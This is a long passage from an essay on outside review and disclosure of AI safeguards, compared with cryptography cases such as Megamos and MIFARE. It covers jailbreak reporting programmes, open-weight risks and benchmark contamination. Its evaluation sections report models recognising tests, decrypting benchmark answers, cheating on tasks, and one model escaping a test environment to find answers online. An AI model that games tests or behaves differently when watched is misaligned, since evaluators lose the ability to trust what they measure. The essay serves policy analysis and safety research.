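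Volkswagen argued that the paper would make it easier to steal millions of its cars. Its legal claim was that the researchers had improperly obtained a confidential cipher. A 1999 English judgment allows someone who buys a product to take it apart to learn how it works. However, the researchers had extracted the cipher from a €1,000 programming tool instead of slicing open the chip, which would have cost around €50,000. According to the lawyer's blog motorlaw, the judge, Mr Justice Birss, found the tool's origins "murky" and thought the researchers should have looked into them. He decided that Volkswagen and Thales, which he had added to the case, would probably win at trial.

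He then weighed academic free speech against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars" and gave priority to the cars' security. He would have let the researchers publish their paper without the cipher, but they withdrew the paper, as the conference's organiser, USENIX (2015), later explained. Roel Verdult gave a talk at the conference that omitted the technical core. The University of Birmingham said the ruling "did not uphold the defense of academic freedom and public interest" (quoted in Satter, 2013).

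The judge was especially critical of responsible disclosure, calling it "a self-justification". Carolina and Paterson replied that he had misunderstood the term. His definition included telling the manufacturer in advance but left out the fixed publication date, so he saw keeping to that date as obstinacy. The researchers had given EM nine months, three more than was customary for hardware.

The injunction probably kept little from thieves. Cluley (2015) reports in *Silenced for two years by Volkswagen, car hackers reveal their paper* that the tool's software had been on the internet since 2009. Verdult and Garcia had taken up the subject partly because local police strongly suspected that thieves were already using electronic devices to get past immobilisers. Ross Anderson objected at the time that the order would not stop criminals and would leave honest people ignorant of the problem.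 The motorlaw blog answered that the companies that could fix the problem, Volkswagen and Thales, knew about it.

That answer works for new cars but not for cars already sold. Some owners of those cars could have protected themselves against one of the less demanding attacks by locking the memory in their key fobs, as Verdult and Garcia explained in 2015. The court case was not about that attack, so perhaps this advice could have been published separately and sooner. The full paper appeared 33 months after EM first heard of the flaw, with only one sentence removed, which described part of the chip's calculations. Verdult said that this made the attack much harder to recreate. If so, an arbitrator might have found the same compromise in 2013.

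Communications of the ACM doubted that Volkswagen would have won in the Netherlands. But the facts of the two cases also differed. SecureIDNews (2010) noted that the MIFARE researchers had worked out the cipher mainly by studying how the card and reader communicated. NXP therefore could not accuse them of relying on a dubious tool. NXP had also received direct notice, unlike Volkswagen. Both rulings were preliminary, made in a hurry before a full trial.

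### A hash in place of a paper

While the injunction was in force, Verdult and colleagues published a short document containing a disclaimer, a reference and a string of 128 letters and digits, which was a cryptographic hash of the banned paper. A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, in this case 512 bits. Anyone who has the file can compute the number, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the number.

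If *P* is the paper, the researchers published

*h* = *H*(*P*).

They could later show *P* to anyone, who would compute *H*(*P*) and compare the result with *h*. Changing a single comma in *P* would produce a completely different hash. To find another paper with the same hash, a cheat would need about 2⁵¹² attempts by trial and error. Preparing two papers with matching hashes in advance, and choosing later which one to reveal, would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which is also hopeless.

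The researchers labelled the hash a "historical claim". It let them prove what they had written by 2013 without revealing any of it, in case someone else published the same attack first or accused them of adding to the paper later. The version published in 2015 has a different hash because it lacks the deleted sentence, so only someone with the original can check the claim.

A person who finds a jailbreak could publish a hash of the report in the same way, first adding random characters to the report if the prompt is short enough to guess. The hash would protect the finder's claim to have been first, but it would not show that the jailbreak worked, and users would learn nothing from it about the danger.

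### Where to report a jailbreak

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain that many developers offer no official way to report jailbreaks, that most existing programmes impose lasting confidentiality, and that developers grade reports by their own unpublished standards. Both have found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models. Gleave also runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments, so he knows the existing reporting channels well but would also benefit from better ones.

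They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had any specific route for reporting jailbreaks. The terms vary a good deal, even within one company.

| Programme | Who can take part | What the finder may disclose | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, weapons risks | People it accepts | Nothing without permission | Bounty |
| Anthropic, weapons risks | People it accepts | Nothing without permission, even after repair | Bounty |
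| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | Findings, once the timing is agreed, and reports to other affected developers | None |

OpenAI's terms make "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" confidential. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, but it is unclear whether either company's programme on weapons risks (help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons) allows the finder to warn other developers. The first developer could therefore repair its own model while its competitors' models remained exposed.

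Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic opened the cyber programme when Fable 5 returned from its suspension, through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this timing explains the difference, because Anthropic was under pressure to show that it could handle cyber reports and faced no similar pressure over weapons.

The timing supports them, but the two risks also differ. A stolen password can be changed and faulty software repaired, but nobody can withdraw instructions for a nerve agent once someone has read them. That is a good reason to keep the prompts and the model's answers secret, but not to forbid a researcher from saying, a year after the repair, that a universal jailbreak had existed and how long the developer took to deal with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave take roughly this position. They would let finders describe their work in general terms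 after a repair or an agreed period, and would always allow them to inform governments and other affected developers.

Strict confidentiality terms can also lead to the public disclosure they are meant to prevent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many people who find jailbreaks publish them on X instead of agreeing to permanent silence. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market. By that reasoning, its cyber programme has a different weakness, which is that it pays nothing.

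Anthropic also finds flaws in other companies' products. Its published *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out principles for these cases, which take account of the security industry's established practices. The principles generally don't cover what outsiders report to Anthropic, for which it has a separate policy.

Google says it excludes jailbreaks from its disclosure programme because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it prefers users to report them through its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, using a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting unlawful content. Neither let them explain how a jailbreak worked, and neither guaranteed a reply. They also dispute Google's reason, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

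Slow repair is hardly a reason to make jailbreaks difficult to report, since engineers need good examples of what goes wrong. Google may well be right that it cannot fix jailbreaks in its models quickly, but programmes for ordinary software flaws also receive reports about problems that take years to solve.

The worst case they describe involves SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, whose bounty programme directs model problems to an email address. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak, attaching redacted evidence that the model would give detailed guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. The two authors suggest that developers may avoid acknowledging reports because a record of a known flaw could help someone sue them for negligence. This is plausible. In April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill limiting developers' liability,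 though it later retreated from that position, which shows that the companies think about lawsuits but doesn't explain why SpaceXAI left this email unanswered.

Developers who do reply still decide how serious the problem is. Gleave says the companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute the severity of its findings and promise no particular action. The companies like to advertise how well their models resist outside testers, so they have a motive to understate how serious a finding is. The draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks would at least make the grading criteria public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would add an appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and it would have to include each such decision in published statistics.

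### Sending one report to everyone affected

Piao, Li and Woods (2026), in *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features*, write that a first wave of companies has begun to adapt its disclosure practices to AI, but that how companies define and explain those practices is largely undocumented. *FLARE-AI* (2026) examined 12 reporting systems run by developers, cybersecurity groups and organisations that collect AI flaws. It found that people often do not know what to report or where, and that the groups receiving reports seldom share them, so someone who finds a flaw affecting five models may have to fill in five different forms.

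The paper accompanies a free tool of the same name, which its makers designed after consulting 49 experts at 32 organisations. The finder of a flaw answers a few questions, and the tool sends one report to everyone who needs to see it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced its release on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They called it a demonstration, and so far it delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them.

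Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has taken reports of software flaws, passed them to every affected company, helped to arrange repairs and published advisories afterwards. Because CERT/CC also knows about the flaw, the software's maker cannot bury the report indefinitely. A similar coordinator could have warned Volkswagen directly, so that the Megamos researchers did not have to rely on the chipmaker, EM, to do it.

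According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists at the university review reports from the tool. If they think a report warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the developers and with other companies that build on their models. They can also give the flaw a number in the public catalogue that security staff use to track vulnerabilities.

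An AI flaw fits this system a little less neatly than a software bug. A program with a bug usually fails the same way each time, while a jailbreak may work on three attempts out of ten, and on some questions but not others. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) therefore asks finders to state how often the bad output appears for the relevant prompts. A developer could then check the claim, see which reports matter most, and measure whether its repair worked.

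Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an organisation like CERT/CC that specialises in AI. It would check who is submitting reports, grade them by a common standard, inform the affected developers and governments at the same time, and publish statistics on how long repairs take. Developers would pay for the bounties, which would create some of the same difficulty as auditors' fees. The organisation would also hold an archive of jailbreaks, many of them still unpatched, so it would need very good security.

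None of this works unless AI developers cooperate. *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (Myers) quotes Shayne Longpre, who helped create the tool, as saying of an earlier version of the plan that "we need companies to change their policies".

### Protecting people who test in good faith

Carolina and Paterson expected the Megamos injunction to discourage other researchers, especially newcomers who could not risk spending years on a paper that a judge might then ban. Testers of AI models have similar worries. Asking a model for dangerous material breaks most developers' terms of use, even if the tester only wants to see whether the model refuses. The developer could close the tester's account or, in principle, sue.

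Anti-hacking laws increase the uncertainty. According to Lawfare, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK Computer Misuse Act often fail to separate malicious hacking from honest research. *Above the Parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) is the first interview-based study of how researchers experience this risk, which people had previously debated mostly from anecdotes. Interviews can help explain why researchers dropped a project, but they cannot establish how many projects were never started.

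The usual proposal is a safe harbour, a promise by the developer not to punish people who follow reasonable rules, such as leaving real users' data alone and reporting a flaw before publishing it. The 2025 reporting plan calls on developers to offer one. Many technology companies already make this promise in their programmes for reporting ordinary security flaws. But most AI developers exclude jailbreaks from these programmes, so a tester cannot be confident that the promise applies.

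A company's promise also binds only that company. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy did not prevent private lawsuits, and a later administration can change it. Lawmakers could resolve this by writing an exception into the anti-hacking laws. Until they do, a tester's legal position depends largely on the developer's goodwill, even though the review is meant to be independent. Evaluators who work under contract avoid most of this problem because the contract gives them permission, so a safe harbour is needed mainly for testers whom no developer has invited.

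### Replacing cards and retraining classifiers

Some operators took a long time to replace MIFARE Classic. London began replacing its Oyster cards in 2009, swapping them gradually as passengers renewed or topped them up. The operator planned to start with more than a million travel passes for pensioners, according to NFC Times. In the Netherlands, cards already issued were valid for five more years, and the operator could not switch off the old system before then. The Dutch campaign group Privacy First complained in *Problems with OV-chipcard persist as ever* that new cards would have to imitate the old ones in the meantime and so would inherit many of their problems.

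The Dutch card is still in use. Mobility Payments reports that the transport authorities have postponed its retirement from March 2027 to the end of that year, nearly 20 years after Radboud's warning. They estimate that replacing it will cost €100 million to €150 million. The weak cipher accounts for only part of that cost, because the new system also lets passengers pay by bank card. The operator also had other protections in its software and central records, which made the change less urgent.

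Anthropic, by contrast, restored Fable 5 with a new classifier in less than three weeks, and the repair reached every customer at once. It had also withdrawn the model within hours of the government's order, whereas a transport operator that discovered a serious flaw could not have recalled every card within a day.

Retraining a classifier to be stricter tends to block more honest users, whereas strengthening a card's cipher makes it no harder for passengers with genuine cards to get through the gate. Take the chat service described earlier, which receives five million requests a day, 50 of them attempted jailbreaks. If retraining causes the classifier to block another 0.1% of harmless requests, it will turn away about 5,000 more of them each day, or 100 for every attempted jailbreak. Anthropic accepted an increase in blocked harmless requests with Fable 5's new classifier.

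A repair may also leave similar flaws in place. Moving from a 48-bit cipher to AES prevents an attacker from searching every key, whatever equipment they have. Training a classifier to recognise one jailbreak gives no comparable assurance about others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four leading models, using combinations of simple techniques that were already public. With so many available, closing one may delay an attacker by only an afternoon. Hardware makers have also made incomplete repairs, as with the hardened MIFARE cards and TETRA's timekeeping, but they at least had a sound published cipher to move to.

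Cards and car keys needed review before deployment because repairing them later was so slow and expensive. That reason is much weaker for a model on its developer's servers. For many kinds of misuse, it may be good enough for the developer to watch for jailbreaks after release and fix them as they appear. This is not enough for the gravest kinds, because fixing a jailbreak does nothing about a weapon the model has already helped someone make. Review before release is therefore most valuable where a single successful jailbreak could do irreversible harm.

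Some reporting already happens before deployment. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in classifiers it had not yet deployed publicly. A flaw found then delays the release, but no user has been exposed to it.

### Biosecurity as an alternative comparison

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer who moved into biosecurity, and Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, have suggested that biosecurity, the protection of people from dangerous organisms, is a better comparison for AI than computer security. Biosecurity specialists guard what they learn about weaknesses much more closely than cryptographers do, because the weaknesses are so hard to fix. The human immune system can't be patched like software, and a vaccine takes months or years to develop and then has to reach billions of people. If a researcher publishes a new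 way to cause an epidemic, hoping to force someone to act, nobody may be able to act in time.

On this view, people who cite MIFARE Classic are generalizing from a field where flaws can be repaired and do unusually little harm. Even there, replacing the cards took years, but the worst result was some stolen journeys and opened doors. If nobody knows how to make a language model reliably refuse, each published jailbreak gives attackers a method that developers cannot fully block. Shevlane and Dafoe raise a similar worry about weaknesses that no patch can remove.

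Biosecurity is a good comparison for the information that a jailbroken model might give out, particularly about weapons. It fits the safeguard itself less well because a closed model, unlike the human body, has an owner who can repair or withdraw it. The comparison would be much closer for a model whose weights anyone could download, since its developer could not repair the copies.

Biologists have not always been as guarded as the comparison implies. Quartz's *You can read about how to spread bird flu* reported in 2013 that the public could study research on how bird flu might spread but not how Volkswagen's immobilisers worked. Scientific journals had published the bird flu experiments the year before, although a US advisory board had at first asked them to leave out the details.

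Guarded disclosure can still include outside inspection. American laboratories that work with the most dangerous organisms must register with the government and admit its inspectors, who may see much that the public never will. An AI developer that followed this example would not publish its worst jailbreaks, but it would have to admit inspectors.

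## What changes when the object is a model or an evaluation

AI models differ from car keys in several ways, including the one that the comparison with biosecurity starts from. The argument's sixth premise is that none of these differences removes the reasons for outside review. Some do defeat the strong reading, under which a developer publishes its safeguard and lets anyone attack it. The weak reading, under which independent experts examine the safeguard in confidence, holds up better, though reviewers of a model can be less sure of their conclusions than reviewers of a cipher.

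### Weights cannot be recalled

The designers of AES could publish their cipher without giving away anything that needed protecting, because users' keys stayed secret and the designers wanted people to use the cipher. A developer that publishes a model's weights, however, gives away all of the model's capabilities. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers, access controls or monitoring. Refusal training comes with the weights, but whoever holds them can usually remove it with a little further training.

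Publishing a cipher can help attackers too, but only by revealing existing flaws. Anyone can now learn that TEA7 has an effective strength of 56 bits, but ETSI did not weaken the cipher by publishing it. A model's safeguards could work perfectly on the developer's servers but be gone within hours of the model's release, and the developer cannot find or delete the copies. The Decoder quotes the UK AI Security Institute's warning of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" as open models become better at hacking.

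Hall and colleagues compare worries about AI misuse with the long argument over encrypted messaging. Security researchers overwhelmingly supported encrypted messaging, even though criminals use it too, because the same encryption protects journalists and dissidents. The parallel is limited, as they acknowledge, because an AI model can write the code for a cyberattack, while an encrypted messenger can only hide a conversation about one.

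Keeping weights closed may only delay the danger. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A delay of several months still helps if defenders use it to repair the software that such models could attack.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot launched its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK institute and CAISI released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32% on 41 exploit-writing tasks, while GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks, scored 24%. K3 never managed to run code of its choice on a target, which the leading models did on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. It completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders in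 one attempt out of ten. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

This was close to what the weak reading asks for. Independent experts tested K3 before the irreversible step of releasing its weights and published an unfavourable finding about its safeguards. Moonshot still released the weights.

The institutes tested the American closed models with their safeguards switched off to measure the most the models could do, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a reviewer of an open release mainly has to assess what the model can do without them.

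A developer that wants lasting protection in an open model has to make the model less capable of harm. Moonshot tried this in October with K3.1 Pro by leaving material related to cyberattacks out of the training data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) says the company describes K3.1 Pro as its most capable open-weight model of about three trillion parameters. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores below, which come from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws.

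| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Leaving out the material doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still gained 48 percentage points over K3, compared with the 57 it would have gained without the cuts. The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement, perhaps because a model that is good at programming can work out much of what was left out. Someone with the weights could also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

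Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside Moonshot could check these numbers until the weights came out. Publication lets everyone check them, as it does for a cipher, but an outsider who then finds that the cuts did not work is too late to do anything about it.

The strong reading therefore fails for any safeguard that is part of the model, because releasing weights cannot be undone. It also fails for a classifier's weights if copying them would help attackers practise. The weak reading becomes more important for the same reason, since operators were able to replace MIFARE cards, though slowly and expensively, whereas a developer cannot replace weights that strangers have downloaded.

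Without releasing the weights, a developer can still describe what a safeguard is supposed to stop, how its parts fit together, how testers measured it and where it failed. Anthropic did some of this for Fable 5. Outsiders can use such a description to criticise the approach, but they cannot confirm that the system works as described without access to it.

### Examining weights without taking them

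Reviewers can study a model's internals without receiving a copy of its weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls this "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators can run any procedure they like on the model. For example, they could look for hidden phrases that trigger bad behaviour, or retrain the model for a new task and measure whether it became less safe.

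Tlaie and Farrell thought working at the developer's offices was the best arrangement but not yet feasible, so they focused on remote access. METR carried out its first assessment inside Anthropic the following year. Remote access may still be useful for small research groups or evaluators in another country.

Charnock and colleagues discuss two cryptographic aids. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can run a program on confidential data without showing the data to the program's owner. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone demonstrate that a statement is true without revealing why. A developer might use such a proof to show that a test result came from a particular model while keeping the weights secret. Neither aid is ready for routine use on the largest models, because the computations are too demanding and the tools are awkward to use.

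Access can also leak more than the developer intended. Charnock and colleagues note that a reviewer who can retrain a model and study its classifiers will learn ways around them, and that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal its size. Other industries handle similar risks with on-site document rooms, accounts that expire automatically and records of every file opened. Hurel and colleagues recommend that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluations.

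### Tests that models have already seen

Knowing every attack in advance gives a cipher's designer no unfair advantage, because a cipher that resists them all is a better cipher, and the attacks remain good tests of the next one. But a model trained on a test's questions may do well on them without being any better at the work the test is meant to measure.

This happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems drawn from real repairs to 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the unrepaired code, and passes if its repair satisfies tests it cannot see. OpenAI created the set in August 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, with three reviewing each problem. It became a standard measure of progress, and OpenAI used it in tracking dangerous capabilities.

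In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that should have been nearly impossible. One required a setting with a particular name, which the problem never mentioned. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes.

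OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's identification number.

The test was also faulty. OpenAI examined 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently and found serious defects in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Many of the hidden tests rejected correct repairs because they checked for details the description had left out. If no model could pass those 82 without having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so much of any further improvement would have come from memorized answers.

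OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but that about 30% of the problems were broken. At least ten percentage points of the best score must therefore have come from broken problems, some of which accepted incomplete repairs.

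A model that can search the web may be able to find a test's answers even if it never saw the test during training. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model identified which public test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Encrypting answers gives little protection if the model can also find out how to decrypt them. Kimi K3 drew attention in August for escaping a restricted test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

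These examples measure capability, but tests of safeguards can become uninformative in the same way. If a developer trained a classifier on every harmful prompt in a published set, it would block them all but might miss the next one an attacker wrote. Hall and colleagues relate the problem to Goodhart's law, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They still see important benefits in disclosing metrics, partly because anyone checking a system for bias needs to know what its makers optimised it for.

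The strong reading therefore fails for test questions, though it can still hold for the method of testing. The weak reading also holds, but a reviewer who reuses the same questions must keep them from the company under review, a requirement cryptographers never had.

### Keeping tests secret from developers

Jono (2024), in *Closed-Source Evaluations*, argued for going further, under the motto "Public tripwires are no tripwires". The argument mainly concerned tools for detecting deception inside a model. A model trained to satisfy such a tool may learn to get past it without becoming more honest. Jono proposed that trusted evaluators acquire new tools, use them only to test finished models, and tell developers that a model had failed but not what it had failed on.

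This would keep the tests informative for longer, but the developer would have trouble fixing a flaw that nobody would describe. The developer could also keep retraining the model without knowing the flaw until the model passed, and would learn a little about the test from each verdict.

Outsiders could not check a secret test either. Engineers prepared SWE-bench Verified carefully but still missed defects in at least 82 of its 500 problems. Later reviewers found these defects because they could compare the problems with the answers. A secret test of an AI safeguard might contain just as many mistakes, and a developer that failed it unfairly would have no way to show this. Trust in a secret test would thus depend on insiders' approval, as it did for the secret ciphers. Jono set aside the question of who would monitor the evaluators, guessing only that monitoring them would be easier than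 building tools that models cannot learn to satisfy. A commenter on the proposal doubted that evaluators had enough power to announce that a leading model had failed without regulators' support.

A compromise is to publish the procedure and hold back the questions. Evaluators would explain how they write and grade questions, release a few old ones as examples, and let a second independent group inspect the rest. If a model failed, the evaluators could show the developer some of the failures and use the others to test whether the repair worked more generally. They could also publish a hash of the questions beforehand, as the Megamos researchers did with their banned paper, so they could later show that they hadn't changed the test after seeing the results.

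Keeping an evaluation's questions secret follows Kerckhoffs's principle fairly closely, with the questions as the key, but questions are much more expensive to replace than a random number. For one of its newer benchmarks, OpenAI had experts write private tasks and had trained reviewers grade the answers, an approach it describes as resource-intensive. For questions that become public, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, unique markers that let developers find a test in their training data and remove it. These measures work only when developers cooperate.

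### Models that recognise a test

A car key gives the same response to a challenge no matter who sends it, but an AI model may behave differently if something suggests that it is being tested. It could be more careful than usual, or less careful because it treats the danger as fictional. It could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. It gave each model 746 records of conversations and programming sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. The model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether it looked like an evaluation, and the record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Each model's result was the chance that a randomly chosen test record would score higher than a randomly chosen real-use record, so guessing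 would give 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers did better than its predecessors.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a model considers the question unprompted. A model could also conceal what it had noticed. Every model, including those from other developers, scored records written by Claude models as more like real use. The writer's identity accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores on the real-use records.

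Test recognition also seems to be increasing among models from outside the United States. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was well aligned, because the model's output so often included statements that it was being tested.

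cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses figures that Anthropic obtained by examining its models' internal activity. In 43% of the audit records for Mythos 5.2, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this shape a real choice. For three earlier models the figure was between 32% and 36%. The post complains that Anthropic did not estimate whether the choices became better or worse as a result, which is what a reader of the audit most needs to know.

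*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compares how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in tests and in comparable real work. All six behaved worse in the tests than in the real work. The gaps were largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what the test was about. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it a false one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

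In a smaller experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models on a programming task where they could cheat, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark that measured agents' behaviour. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The researcher called the work tentative, and the result comes from a single task. It may agree with OpenAI's finding, since the added line mentioned both the test and what it measured.

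Some safeguards are more affected than others by the possibility that a model behaves differently when tested. A classifier that checks each request for harmful content probably responds to testers much as it does to other users. Refusal training is more exposed because it relies on the model itself to refuse. If the model answers a dangerous question because it seems fictional, a jailbreak could look more serious than it is. Tests of how a model acts on its own are the most affected. A favourable result from a short outside test of this kind is weaker evidence of safety than a cryptographer's failure to break a cipher is of the cipher's security.

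This doesn't invalidate either reading, but reviewers would need more than the usual black-box access. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. Reviewers would need access to a model's internals to repeat this kind of experiment. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison required records of real use, which normally only the developer has.

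Publishing a test's details may also help models recognise it later. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) suggests that developers remove information about particular tests and oversight methods from training data. People could still read about the methods, but new models would not learn them in training. Cam says the proposal rests mostly on intuition so far, and it would not help against a model that could look the information up.

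### The version that reviewers saw

AES has not changed since it became a standard in 2001, so a cryptographer who studies it today can build on everything others have found. Findings about one version of an AI model may not hold for the next. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and had released Fable 5.2 by November. Fable 5.1 was easier to attack than Fable 5 in one study, and Fable 5.2 responded to peralice's added line, while Fable 5.1 hardly did.

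Reviewers may not see the released version even at launch. Several of Fable 5's outside testers attacked similar safeguards on an older model. Anthropic ran its automated alignment assessment on Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar because the underlying model was the same. That inference is reasonable for the model's own tendencies, but customers use the model together with its safeguards, and Fable 5's safeguards differ from Mythos 5's.

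Hardware also changed between versions, but its ciphers usually stayed the same, so what researchers knew about CRYPTO1 still helped them attack the hardened MIFARE cards.

Charnock and colleagues classify an evaluation as long if it takes more than 20 working days. A developer that changes its safeguards every month would have replaced them by the time such a review ended. Under the strong reading, outsiders who studied a published safeguard could face the same delay. Frequent change is therefore a good reason to repeat reviews rather than rely on one before launch.

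Reviewers need not start again after every update. A minor one might need only a black-box test, the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' access levels. But someone has to decide which updates are minor, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to say that most are. Charnock and colleagues also want outsiders to keep access to old versions, so that others can repeat a published test on the same model and the developer cannot dismiss without evidence a bad result as out of date.

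A developer could also publish a hash of the weights that reviewers examined. An on-site inspector could then confirm that the weights on the company's servers were identical. Customers could not check this, because they never see the weights. The hash would also not cover safeguards outside the model unless the developer included them.

### Systems without an exact description

A cipher's short description determines every output, so two engineers working independently can build AES from the standard and get identical results. When researchers extracted TETRA's ciphers from a radio, they could see the weakness of TEA1 directly in the procedure that shortened its key.

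Nobody can read a model's behaviour from its design in this way. The design specifies how the numbers in the network combine, but the numbers themselves come from training. Hall and colleagues point out that the untrained model is not enough to analyse a system's properties, and publishing the training data may expose private or copyrighted material. Even with the data and the weights, a reviewer would have to run the model to learn most of what it does. Tlaie and Farrell add that developers themselves have limited insight into how their models work, and that one model can behave very differently in different products.

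Developers publish statements of how they want a model to behave. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to act consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. A reviewer can look for violations of this standard, as the audit of Mythos 5.2 did, but the standard describes an aim, so nobody could use it to predict what the model would do in a particular case.

Refusal training therefore cannot satisfy the strong reading, because there is no publishable description from which an outsider could find the flaws. The weak reading still applies, but reviewers have to rely on samples of behaviour and on partial methods of examining the model's internals. They can confidently report the failures they find but can say much less about those they miss.

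Hall and colleagues observe that security engineers rarely have a complete description of what "secure" means either. Engineers therefore use threat models to state which attacks a system should withstand and which it may fail to resist. Hall and colleagues would like AI developers to do the same, in enough detail that anyone who thinks of a new threat can check whether the developer claims to cover it. A reviewer could then test whether the system withstands the attacks the developer says it does.

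Some AI safeguards already have an exact description. Fixed rules outside the model, such as Progent's, are ordinary software, and a developer could publish them without publishing the weights.
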